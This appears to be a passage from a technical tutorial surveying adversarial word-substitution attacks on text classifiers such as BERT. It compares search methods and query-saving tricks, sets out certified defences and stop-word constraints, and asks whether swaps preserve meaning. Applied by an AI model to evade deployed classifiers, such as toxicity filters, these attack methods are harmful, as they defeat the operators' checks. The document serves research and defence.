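Lei and colleagues offer proofs of submodularity for two kinds of network, both much simpler than real classifiers. One is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, positive weights and a concave activation function. The usual activation functions are not concave over their whole range, and the recurrent network in their experiments had 512 hidden units.

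The other is a convolutional network, which applies filters to short windows of words and keeps each filter's largest response. Its windows must not overlap, its output weights must not be negative, and the attacker may use only swaps that raise the filters' responses. Under these conditions, the attacker can only add evidence for the target label. Removing evidence for the current label is different because a filter's largest response stays high until the attacker has swapped every word that triggers it, as with "superb" and "moving". A "banana" attack probably works mostly by removing evidence, so the theorem would not apply to it.

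The stated conditions are also not quite sufficient. Suppose one two-word window has a response of 0, swapping either of its words adds 1, and another window has a response of 1.5. Either swap alone leaves the maximum at 1.5, but both together raise it to 2, so the second swap adds more than the first. The result is guaranteed only if each window contains a single word.

Experiments in the same work suggest that changing several words at once helps. Lei and colleagues used the gradient to pick the five most sensitive words, tried combinations of replacements for them, kept the best combination and repeated. Against a convolutional network, with at most 20% of the words changed, this succeeded on 45.4% of news articles, compared with 28.4% for greedy search one word at a time, and took about a fifth as long. Part of the advantage came from the victim model randomly switching off 5% of its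 units even when classifying, which could hide the effect of a single swap.

### A benchmark of search methods

To isolate the effect of the search, Yoo and colleagues gave every search the same permitted swaps. They used TextAttack to run the searches on BERT and on an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 short film reviews. They also ran them on BERT with 1,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They tested each of these five pairings of model and dataset with three sources of synonyms, each with its own constraints, for 15 comparisons in all. The searches had no query limit.

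Two of the searches, the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues and particle swarm optimisation, work with a population of 60 altered texts for up to 20 rounds. In particle swarm optimisation, each text changes partly at random and partly by taking words from either its own best version so far or the population's.

These are the results for BERT with synonyms from WordNet. The query counts are averages over successful attacks only, so they exclude the queries made in failed attacks.

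| Search | Yelp: success | Yelp: queries | Film reviews: success | Film reviews: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 53.9% | 118 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Ranking by gradient | 53.7% | 94 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Ranking by deletion | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Ranking by [UNK] | 55.3% | 232 | 55.6% | 40 |
| Ranking by weighted score | 58.2% | 395 | 58.2% | 71 |
| Full greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
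| Beam search, width 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

On the long Yelp reviews, full greedy search needed more than six times as many queries as ranking by [UNK], and its success rate was 8 percentage points higher. On the short film reviews, it needed less than twice as many queries. On very short texts, ranking can need more queries than full greedy search. On SNLI, with one source of synonyms, ranking by [UNK] took 22 queries on average and full greedy search took 7.

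Ranking words by [UNK] beat random order in all 15 comparisons, but by less than 5 points in 12 of them. The difference is usually small, probably because a search without a limit on swaps eventually tries every permitted word, whatever the order. Order would matter more with a tight limit on the number of changed words. Even without such a limit, ranking raised the success rate on Yelp from 72.3% to 92.3% in one comparison, which used synonyms from HowNet, another dictionary database.

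Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and ranking for anything longer than a few sentences. Beam search or particle swarm suits an attacker who wants the highest success rate on long texts, however many queries it takes. Particle swarm is hard to justify under most query limits, since it took about 6 times as many queries as beam search (leaving out one extreme case) for an average gain of 1.2 points. There is little reason to use the genetic algorithm, which used more queries than beam search in 11 of the 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in only one. The weighted score used more queries than full greedy search in 8 of the 15 and was less successful on average.

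Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024) later reached a similar conclusion in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, on a task where people do try to evade classifiers. They tried to make abusive-language classifiers label toxic posts as benign by changing at most 10% of the words. They compared the four rankings with beam search and a genetic algorithm, and recommend ranking by [UNK].

### Learning from earlier queries

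All these searches start afresh with every text. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, reused the results of earlier queries. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict from the words of a query whether it would change the label. The attacker then ranks the words of the next text by the model's coefficients, without querying the victim. Li and Yang also needed fewer queries to choose replacements. When a swap lowers the probability sharply, they record its direction in the space of word vectors, and for the next word they test only the synonyms that lie in the most similar direction.

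Adding the two changes to TextFooler's search cut the average number of queries for long film reviews from 1,134 to 404, while BERT's accuracy under attack stayed about the same (13.4%, against 13.6% before). The ranking alone cut the number to 430, but the attack then changed 8.7% of the words instead of 6.1%. On news items, the combined method cut the queries from 357 to 188 but raised the share of changed words from 22.0% to 26.6%.

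The reported reduction for the genetic algorithm is much larger, from 6,493 queries to 212. It is less informative, though, because Li and Yang took the first figure from another group's paper and got the second from their own version of the algorithm.

Such savings matter to an attacker who pays for access. Li and Yang estimate that 1,000 queries to a commercial text classifier cost between $0.50 and $1, and thousands of near-identical texts could also alert the operator. But the method saves queries only for someone who uses many texts to attack the same model, since the first text still needs an ordinary ranking.

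### What a failed search proves

A successful attack produces an altered text, which proves that some permitted combination of swaps changes the label, but a failed attack proves only that the label stayed the same on the texts the search tested. In the longer of the two failed "banana" attacks on news items, the search tested 3,655 of the $2^{85} - 1$ (about $4 \times 10^{25}$) possible altered texts.

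In the benchmark, with one source of synonyms and the same swaps allowed, ranking words by [UNK] changed BERT's answer on 33.2% of the Yelp reviews, and particle swarm changed it on 47.2%. The ranking attack therefore failed on at least 14% of the reviews even though a successful combination of swaps existed. A better search than particle swarm might succeed on even more reviews.

A failed search does prove robustness if it tested every permitted text. The first round of full greedy search tests every single swap, so if none changes the label, the model is robust to any one swap. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as more swaps are allowed. With 40 words and 50 candidates for each, there are 2,000 ways to make one swap and 1.95 million ways to make two. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed at most eight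 neighbours per word and any number of swaps, which gave a typical film review $10^{31}$ versions.

A certificate is a proof that no permitted combination of swaps changes the model's prediction, calculated without testing the combinations one by one. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. The model's true accuracy against the best possible attack is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under any particular attack.

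### Interval bounds

Jia and colleagues start from the list of words that may stand at each position. For every coordinate of the word vectors, they take the smallest and largest value in the list. This gives a box that contains all the permitted words. They then work out, layer by layer, the range of values each unit in the network can take. For a unit that computes $\sum_j a_j z_j + b$, where each $z_j$ lies between $\ell_j$ and $u_j$, the smallest possible output is

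$$\ell_{\text{out}} = \sum_{a_j > 0} a_j \ell_j + \sum_{a_j < 0} a_j u_j + b$$

If the lowest possible score for the correct label still gives the correct answer, the text has a certificate.

However, a box also contains points that don't correspond to any word. Suppose the vectors are (1.0, 0.2) for "good", (1.4, 0.5) for "great" and (0.6, 0.1) for "fine", and the classifier outputs "positive" when $2z_1 - z_2$ is above 1. The three words score 1.8, 2.3 and 1.1, so no swap changes the output. But the box runs from 0.6 to 1.4 and from 0.1 to 0.5, and its lowest score is $2 \times 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.7$. Because this is below 1, the calculation fails to certify the classifier, even though it is robust to these swaps.

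Such slack grows from layer to layer, so Jia and colleagues trained their networks to keep the bounds tight, by adding the worst-case loss to the ordinary one. These are the results for a convolutional network on film reviews:

| Training | Accuracy under a genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly swapped copies of the training texts | 35.2% | 0.3% |
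| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

For the network in the last row, the true figure lies between 74.2% and 75.0%. For the network trained on swapped copies, it could be from 0.3% to 35.2%, so the apparent gain over standard training may be partly due to the attack failing. Computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

Training for tight bounds lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. An LSTM's certified accuracy was 63.0%, lower than the convolutional network's, probably because an LSTM's calculations form a longer chain. All of these networks were much smaller than BERT.

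A simpler defence would be to give all synonyms the same vector, so that swapping them has no effect. Jia and colleagues found that this destroys too much information, because chains of near-synonyms would merge 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words into a single group that includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Random substitution

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) presents a way to certify BERT using only its outputs. The method replaces each word of the input with one drawn at random from a set of its neighbours, runs the classifier on the result, and repeats this 5,000 times. The most frequent label is the output of the new, "smoothed" classifier.

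An attacker's swap can change this answer only by changing which random texts come up. If "good" and "great" have nearly the same neighbours, swapping one for the other hardly matters. Let $q_i$ be the share of neighbours that word $i$ has in common with its least similar permitted synonym. When the attacker may swap every word, the frequency of any label can move by at most

$$q_X = 1 - \prod_i q_i$$

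The smoothed classifier is robust if the correct label leads the runner-up by more than $2q_X$. For a text with two replaceable words and overlaps of 0.95 and 0.90, $q_X = 1 - 0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.145$, so a vote of 80% to 20%, a lead of 0.60, is well above the required 0.29. Because the frequencies are estimated from a sample, Ye and colleagues subtract a margin from the lead, here about 0.05, to keep the risk of a false certificate at 1% or less. With ten replaceable words and overlaps of 0.90, $2q_X$ would be 1.30, which is more than the largest possible lead of 1.

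Long reviews can still get certificates because many words have exactly the same neighbours as their synonyms. Ye and colleagues link words through chains of synonyms and use up to 100 linked words as neighbours. In any group of fewer than 100 linked words, all members have the same neighbours, so swaps among them don't affect the smoothed classifier.

For a convolutional network on film reviews, increasing the number of neighbours from 20 to 100 raised certified accuracy from 65.6% to 81.2% and slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered text, from 88.5% to 88.1%. With 1,000 neighbours, certified accuracy fell to 65.1% and accuracy on unaltered text fell to 67.5%.

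For BERT, the certified accuracy was 87.35%. Without smoothing, BERT scored 91% on unaltered reviews and 20.1% under TextFooler's attack. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't protect BERT when run in the usual way. Smoothing doesn't depend on the model's design, but each certified answer requires 5,000 runs of the model. It is also much less effective on harder tasks. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, certified accuracy was 24.9%, though interval bounds reached only 14.0%.

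Certified accuracies from different papers are not directly comparable. Jia and colleagues' method scored 74.2% in their own test and 79.7% in Ye and colleagues' test, which used a different list of synonyms.

### Growth bounds

A method from 2026 limits how sharply a network's output can change. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, compute bounds $M$ on the first derivatives of the network's outputs and $T$ on the second derivatives, and penalise large values of both during training. If a swap moves the input by $\delta$, output $i$ changes by at most

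$$\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

The second derivatives describe how the effect of one change depends on another, as with "superb" and "moving". Bouri and colleagues argue that particle swarm exploits such interactions more than attacks that swap one word at a time do, so limiting these interactions should help.

They report a "certified robust accuracy" of up to 90.7% on Yahoo questions sorted into ten topics. This figure is the share of 1,000 correctly classified texts that kept their label under a particle swarm attack, so it is an upper bound on robustness, not a certified accuracy in the sense used above. The network classified 63.3% of unaltered questions correctly, compared with 72.6% after standard training. Multiplying 90.7% by 63.3% gives an estimate of about 57% of all questions that would be classified correctly and keep their label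 under attack. The same calculation gives 49% for an earlier version of the method, which limits only first derivatives. The newer version therefore leads by 8 points, compared with 23 in the reported figures.

The formula could in principle yield real certificates, but the second sum would not improve them. The first sum is already a valid bound because $M$ limits the first derivatives everywhere, and adding a positive term only loosens it. If controlling second derivatives makes these networks more robust, the benefit must come from its effect on training. The experiments covered only small networks (a convolutional one and an LSTM with 64 hidden units), with eight neighbours per word.

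### Swaps outside the list

A certificate against synonym swaps doesn't cover a swap to "banana". Ye and colleagues suggest adding a token for unknown words to every word's list of synonyms, but call this naive, and their formula shows why. If "banana" were a permitted replacement for "superb", the overlap $q_i$ would be the share of neighbours the two words have in common, which is close to zero. $q_X$ would then be close to 1, and no text could get a certificate, even against a single swap. Interval bounds would have a similar problem, because the box for each word would have to extend to "banana".

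## Stop words and other limits on which words may change

A failed attack or a certificate applies only to the swaps that the attack's designer allowed. Designers forbid changes to some words in the text, most often stop words, and reject some replacements for the others.

### The stop-word rule

By default, TextAttack uses the English stop-word list from NLTK, a Python library for language processing. The list has fewer than 200 entries, mainly pronouns, articles, auxiliary verbs, prepositions, conjunctions and contractions. If $w_i$ is the word at position $i$ and $S$ is the list, TextAttack lets the attack change only the positions

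$$P = \{\, i : w_i \notin S \,\}$$

When a designer sets several rules about which words may change, TextAttack considers only the positions that all of them allow. It applies these rules before the transformation proposes any replacement, so the attack never queries the model with a stop word replaced.

The match is literal: it is case-sensitive and covers only the listed forms, which include "can" but not "cannot".

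Morris and colleagues included the rule in all 16 of their ready-made attacks, but it applies only to word swaps. TextAttack ignores it for other transformations, such as deleting words. In the current code, the rule therefore has no effect on one of the 16 attacks, input reduction, which deletes as many words as it can without changing the label.

Another rule prevents the attack from changing the same position twice. This guarantees that a full greedy search with synonyms ends, because each round leaves one fewer position to change. Without the rule, a failing attack could switch a word between "film" and "movie" forever. The rule also prevents a word's meaning from drifting over repeated swaps, such as from "great" to "fine" to "thin".

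### Grammar and queries

One reason to spare stop words is that they show a sentence's grammatical structure. In the nonsense sentence "The banana of the banana was dull", a reader can still see which words are nouns. Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, studied function words (grammatical words such as "the" and "of") in 186 languages. In the median language, 95% of determiners, prepositions and conjunctions stood at the edge of a phrase, compared with 58% of adjectives and numerals. They also trained small GPT-2 models on altered versions of Wikipedia. The models learned grammar best from ordinary English and worst from a version without function words.

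The rule also makes the search cheaper. Take the review "The actors are good, but the film is not funny". Five of its ten words are on the list: "are", "but", "the", "is" and "not". The attack may change "The", "actors", "good", "film" and "funny". With "banana" as the only replacement, the numbers of queries are:

| Search | Positions open | Two swaps | Failed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full greedy, with the rule | 5 | 9 | 15 |
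| Full greedy, without it | 10 | 19 | 55 |
| Ranking by deletion, with the rule | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Ranking by deletion, without it | 10 | 12 | 20 |

When an attack ranks words first and succeeds, skipping stop words saves one query per stop word, however many replacements the attack tries. With five stop words and 50 candidates per word, two swaps would take 105 queries instead of 110.

### Negations and relations

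Another reason for the rule is that a single grammatical word can reverse the correct answer. If an attack changes "not funny" to "banana funny" and the classifier switches from "negative" to "positive", the classifier may well be right. Whether the rule prevents this depends on the list. TextFooler has its own list, which TextAttack reproduces in its version of the attack. The two lists differ on some important words:

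| Words | On NLTK's list | On TextFooler's list |
|---|---|---|
| not, no, but | Yes | Yes |
| never, without, nothing | No | Yes |
| very, some, few | Yes | No |
| hardly, lacks, fails | No | No |

Both lists therefore cover the most common negations, but only in lower case. The attack may replace "Not" in "Not funny at all", unless the texts are all in lower case. Neither list protects the negation in a review that says a film "lacks" charm, because "lacks" is an ordinary verb.

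People who use stop-word lists to delete words, by contrast, want negations left off the list. Socket's *revised stopwords* describes a version of NLTK's list, made for sentiment analysis, that leaves out "not" and "won't", as well as "very" and "most".

In an entailment task, a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. TextFooler may change only the hypothesis. If the premise is "The boy ate two of the five apples" and the hypothesis is "The boy ate some apples", changing "some" to "all" makes the hypothesis false. NLTK's stop-word list prevents this swap, but TextFooler's doesn't, so TextFooler would have to reject it for some other reason. NLTK's list contains "under" and "before" but not "behind", so an attack that uses it may still replace "behind" and change the location that the hypothesis describes. No stop-word list prevents an attack from changing "apples" to "pears",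 which also breaks the entailment.

### Dropping the rule

Without a rule against changing stop words, a greedy attack on "The actors are good, but the film is not funny" would probably start with "not". If any word in the vocabulary were allowed as a replacement, the attack might replace it with "very", which makes the review positive in a single swap. Such swaps would raise the attack's success rate and lower its average number of swaps, but neither change would show that the classifier is fragile.

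Other swaps of stop words are harmless. Replacing "but" with "yet" in the same review doesn't change its meaning, so a classifier that changed its answer would clearly be wrong. The rule forbids this swap too. A designer could instead protect only negations, quantifiers and prepositions, since TextAttack accepts any list in place of the default.

### Limits on the replacement

TextAttack has several other rules that restrict only which positions in the text may change. A designer can exclude words below a certain length, words beyond a certain point, or particular phrases. These rules apply regardless of the replacement, so they can't be used to allow "movie" as a replacement for "film" while rejecting "banana". To do that, TextAttack has to compare the candidate with the original or current text.

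The list below gives the main limits of this second kind, with settings from Morris and colleagues. The attacks BAE and BERT-Attack take their replacement words from BERT's predictions for a gap in the text.

| Limit | Example settings |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | Must match, though nouns and verbs may replace each other (TextFooler, HotFlip, BAE) |
| Similarity of the two words' vectors | Cosine of at least 0.5 (TextFooler) or 0.8 (HotFlip) |
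| Similarity of the two texts' vectors | Cosine of at least 0.936 (BAE) or 0.2 (BERT-Attack) |
| Share of words changed | At most 20% (Alzantot and colleagues), 40% (BERT-Attack) or 50% (Kuleshov and colleagues) |
| Language-model score | Only the four best-scoring candidates at each position (Alzantot and colleagues) |

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. BERT-Attack's limit of 0.2 probably rejects very little, because two texts that differ in a few words usually have similar vectors. For the attack by Kuleshov and colleagues on sentiment classifiers, TextAttack gives a different kind of language-model limit of 2 nats, or a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ in probability. TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use* lists none of these limits for the particle swarm attack or for PWWS, a synonym attack based on WordNet, so these two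 rely on their dictionaries to supply suitable words.

The TextFooler paper requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the vectors of a word and its replacement, but TextAttack's version of the attack uses 0.5 because the original code appears to do so. The lower threshold allows the two vectors to be up to 60° apart instead of 46°.

The threshold for whole texts differs because of a programming mistake. The similarity of two texts whose vectors are at an angle $\theta$ (in radians) should be

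$$\mathrm{Sim} = 1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

A minimum similarity of 0.5 would allow any angle up to 90°. The original code left out the division by $\pi$ and so allowed only $\theta \leq 0.5$ radians, or about 29°. TextAttack reproduces this limit by using the correct formula with a minimum of $1 - 0.5/\pi \approx 0.841$. The published attack therefore applied a looser limit to individual words than its paper states, and a much stricter one to whole texts.

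TextAttack's version makes the second comparison within a window of 15 words and skips it for shorter texts. For the ten-word review above, only TextFooler's limits for single words would apply. These would almost certainly reject "banana" as a replacement for "funny".

Such settings can greatly affect an attack's success rate. When Morris and colleagues ran a faster version of the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues on long film reviews, it succeeded on 73.0% of them and changed 4.0% of the words, compared with 97.0% and 14.7% for the original. Morris and colleagues had expected a lower success rate because the faster version has a stricter language-model limit, which compares each replacement with the original word and not with the previous replacement. But the victim models differed, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

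TextFooler still makes some strange swaps despite its combination of limits. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, ran it on customer reviews and found "china" (the country) replaced with "porcelain", and "bill" with "lois", French for "laws". Of 1,800 altered reviews, 598 contained a word with the wrong inflection, 100 a changed name and 22 a foreign word. Tonni and colleagues propose a constraint against each. Of the three, only changed names had a statistically significant effect on how different the altered text seemed to readers, so the constraint on names has the best support.

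### How much models rely on function words

An attack that never changes function words such as "of" or "but" can't show whether changing them would hurt a model's performance. This gap would hardly matter if models mostly ignored those words.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, tested this by deleting words from the input of four language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They used two tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong-4k hides simple facts in up to 4,000 tokens of text from books. The average accuracies of the four models were:

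| Deleted | MMLU | BABILong-4k |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3% | 38.7% |
| Articles | 39.3% | 37.3% |
| Punctuation | 39.2% | 34.8% |
| Stop words | 35.1% | 32.9% |
| Whatever GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 38.0% | 34.2% |

Deleting stop words lowered accuracy for every model on both tests. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B fell the most, from 43.0% to 36.5%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model lost more than a third of its lead over chance. The study's abstract singles out commas, but the experiment deleted all punctuation together, so it doesn't show the effect of removing commas alone.

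Some of the loss from deleting stop words may be unavoidable. A question that asks which statement is "not" true becomes a different question without that word, and no model could be expected to answer the original. Articles carry little meaning, so the results for deleting them are easier to interpret. The average loss was only 1.0 point on MMLU and 1.4 on BABILong-4k. Razzhigaev and colleagues tried to avoid changing the meaning by having GPT-4o delete only stop words and punctuation that didn't affect it. On BABILong-4k, however, two of the models did worse with GPT-4o's deletions than with all stop words and punctuation deleted. This is hard to explain if GPT-4o deleted only what it was told to, so it may also have damaged the long texts in other ways.

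Chokshi (2026), in *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, deleted the stop words on NLTK's list, except negations and question words, from 1,242 prompts for GPT-4o-mini. This removed 29.6% of the tokens. The cosine similarity between the model's old and new responses was 0.857, compared with 0.972 for practically unchanged prompts. In a version with a few extra abbreviations and deletions, similarity was 0.909 for mathematics problems but only 0.674 for HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. Chokshi attributes this to the loss of small words that specify the situation. The study didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so lower similarity doesn't necessarily mean the responses were worse.

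A deletion also shifts all the later words, which a swap doesn't do, so deletion experiments may overstate the damage from a swap.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) chose a word for the model to predict and used line breaks to replace all the articles, prepositions or punctuation marks within a certain distance before it. For comparison, they replaced the same number of content words, such as nouns and verbs. Replacing prepositions did more damage than replacing content words at 16 of 21 distances in OPT-1.3B, a model from Meta, but at none in LLaMA-3.2-1B. These results are rough because the effects differed by up to a factor of two between repeated runs and because line breaks have a function of their own.

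Punctuation is outside the stop-word rule, since a word-swap attack changes only words. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained three models to answer logic questions and then set the internal vectors of full stops and question marks to zero, one layer at a time. In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, accuracy collapsed without these vectors and stayed high when they were the only ones left. The same was true of one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and of none in Google's Gemma. This kind of test shows where a model stores information about a text, but not whether changing a full stop in the input would change the answer.

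### An attack on conjunctions

Attacks aimed at function words are rare. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, carried one out on five classifiers that label Arabic tweets as positive or negative. They replaced conjunctions with others of similar meaning, starting with those that mattered most to the prediction. In a separate attack, they replaced the most important words of any kind with substitutes from AraBERT, an Arabic version of BERT. The accuracies were:

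| Classifier | No attack | Conjunctions replaced | Important words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 36% | 81% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 55% | 50% |
| CAMeLBERT | 95% | 73.5% | 70.7% |
| mBERT | 87% | 83% | 47.8% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 97.5% | 60% |

AraBERT was the most robust of the five models when the attack could replace any important word, and the least robust when it replaced conjunctions. MARBERT lost 39 points in one attack and 1.5 in the other. An evaluation that never replaced conjunctions would have missed the attack that hurt AraBERT more.

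The size of that weakness is less certain. In the example Alajmi and colleagues give, the "conjunction" is a relative pronoun meaning "who", and the replacement is a common misspelling of another relative pronoun. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore be due to unfamiliar spelling. They also used only automatic scores to measure similarity in meaning, so some of the swaps may have changed what the tweets meant.

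## When a changed prediction is a model's error

When an attack changes a classifier's answer, researchers usually conclude that the classifier made a mistake. The argument runs as follows:

1. The attack changed only a small part of the text.
2. The correct answer for the altered text is the same as for the original.
3. The classifier answered correctly before the change and gives a different answer now.
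4. The new answer is therefore an error.

Step 3 holds for every successful attack by definition. Step 1 isn't strictly necessary, because if the correct answer has stayed the same, a different answer is wrong no matter how many words the attack replaced. A small change only makes step 2 slightly more plausible, since deleting a single "not" can reverse the correct answer. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on step 2, and an altered text that satisfies it is a valid adversarial example.

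Whether step 2 holds depends on the replacement and on the word it replaces. In the review "The film was dull", an attack could replace either "film" or "dull":

| Replacement | In place of "film" | In place of "dull" |
|---|---|---|
| "banana" | "The banana was dull": negative | "The film was banana": no correct answer |
| [MASK] | "The [MASK] was dull": negative | "The film was [MASK]": no correct answer |
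| Random word | "The lamp was dull": negative | "The film was lamp": no correct answer; "The film was superb": positive |
| Synonym | "The movie was dull": negative | "The film was boring": negative |

A classifier that answers "positive" is wrong in every case in the middle column. In the right-hand column, it is clearly wrong only when the replacement is a synonym. When the replacement is "banana" or [MASK], greedy search will usually replace "dull", which removes the evidence for the label. If the search can choose any word in the vocabulary, it will prefer "superb" to "lamp" as the replacement, and "positive" is then the correct answer.

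A classifier with two labels must assign one of them to every input, even "The film was banana." If half of all reviews are negative, a good classifier would give each label a probability of about 50% for this sentence, and a tiny difference would decide whether the attack counts as a success.

Longer texts fall in between. In the tutorial's news item about card fraud, the headline still showed the topic after "banana" replaced one word, so the new label may well have been an error. The altered Exxon headline was nearly all "banana", so it has no correct label.

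### What generic words still measure

An attack that replaces words with "banana" shows which words a classifier depends on, whether or not the changed predictions are errors. Some of that dependence is appropriate, such as relying on "dull" to classify a four-word review. But a classifier should not need the name of a news agency to recognise a report about wildfires.

The attack can also show which class a model predicts by default when a text no longer contains evidence for any class. The tutorial's classifier seemed to default to Sci/tech, which would make Sci/tech items harder to attack than others. A researcher could check this by submitting texts that contain only "banana" and stop words, then report success rates separately for each class.

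Finally, the attack can expose overconfidence. AG News has equally many items in each of its four classes, so a classifier with no evidence should give each class about 25%. The tutorial's classifier gave Sci/tech 94% for the altered Exxon headline. Sci/tech was no worse a choice than any other class, but the 94% confidence was unjustified.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, studied this kind of overconfidence with input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the least important word while keeping the model's answer the same. This shortened questions about a paragraph (the SQuAD dataset) to an average of 2.3 words, hypotheses in SNLI's entailment task to 1.5, and questions about images to 2.3. In one case, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

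People did much worse with the reduced inputs. On SQuAD, crowd workers scored 80.6 with the full questions and 31.7 with the reduced ones. On SNLI, their accuracy fell from 76.4% to 27.7% when the correct answer was "entailment", but only from 76.2% to 60.6% when it was "contradiction". Some of the reduced hypotheses may therefore still have contained useful evidence.

In one example from Feng and colleagues, a paragraph says that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford. When they reduced the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", they removed "Broncos" first. The question then had no single answer, but the model still answered "Stanford University" with about the same confidence. If an attacker had replaced "Broncos" with "banana" and the answer had stayed the same, the attack would have counted as a failure and the model would have looked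 robust.

Feng and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by training the models further, on ordinary examples $x$ and reduced ones $\tilde{x}$ together. They maximised

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(p(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally probable. Accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed. The average reduced SQuAD question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and the question about Tesla now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened texts gave no such improvement.

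### The out-of-distribution objection

Another drawback of generic words is that they rarely or never appear in the classifier's labelled training texts. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the problem with a BERT classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. If a researcher measures a word's importance by replacing it with [MASK], the new input is always [MASK] alone, whatever the word was. That input never appeared with a label in training, so BERT's prediction for it depends largely on the random numbers it started from and on other choices made before training. These also partly determine the measured importance of a word such as "dull".

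Hase and colleagues argue that when a single trained model changes its prediction, the replacement caused the change, because nothing else was different. They reject earlier critics' claim that nobody can tell whether the missing word or the unfamiliar input was responsible. The tutorial's classifier therefore changed its label because "banana" replaced "card", but this doesn't show that it had learned from its training data to treat "card" as evidence for Sci/tech. Its fallback on Sci/tech could also be an accident. The tutorial tested only one classifier, and a second BERT classifier trained from a different random start might fall back on Sports.

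Some odd inputs, however, get answers that aren't arbitrary. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 of their reduced SNLI examples to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction as the first model 81.3% of the time. That is far more than chance would produce with three possible labels, so both models had probably learned similar associations with the few remaining words.

Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words, using BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. Accuracy fell least when they used [MASK] or made the network ignore the removed positions. Setting the words' vectors to zero gave accuracy up to 10.5 points lower than using [MASK]. Filling the gaps with words that another model predicted as likely was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, perhaps because the new words added evidence of their own. Hase and colleagues did not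 test a fixed ordinary word such as "banana" as a replacement.

One solution is to make texts with missing words familiar to the model by training it on an extra copy of each text with 50% to 95% of the tokens hidden. Each copy keeps its original label, even if the evidence for that label is hidden, because over many copies the model learns how often each label goes with the words that remain. For example, if half of the reviews with no visible words are positive, it learns to give such reviews a 50% chance of being positive. The extra training lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

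The extra training also made the models much less sensitive to the removal of important words. On a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, removing the words found by the best search lowered an ordinary model's confidence by 72.8 points on average, compared with 47.8 points after the extra training. Up to a third of the original effect may therefore have come from unfamiliar input, although the retrained models may also have learned to use more of the passage.

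### Do synonym attacks keep the meaning?

Synonyms should avoid both problems, because they leave the evidence in place and are ordinary words. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, tested whether the replacements in four well-known attacks keep the meaning. They ran the attacks on BERT classifiers for AG News and for short Yelp reviews. For each attack, they showed crowd workers 100 pairs of original and replacement words, and another 100 pairs with a little surrounding text. Ten workers rated each pair on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree" that the replacement preserves the meaning.

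| Attack | Success on AG News | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

BERT-Attack and BAE, which use BERT's predictions to choose replacement words, did worst. A word can fit a sentence and still change its meaning, as "superb" does in place of "dull". The ratings for PWWS fell sharply when the workers saw the context, since a synonym for one sense of a word is often wrong for another.

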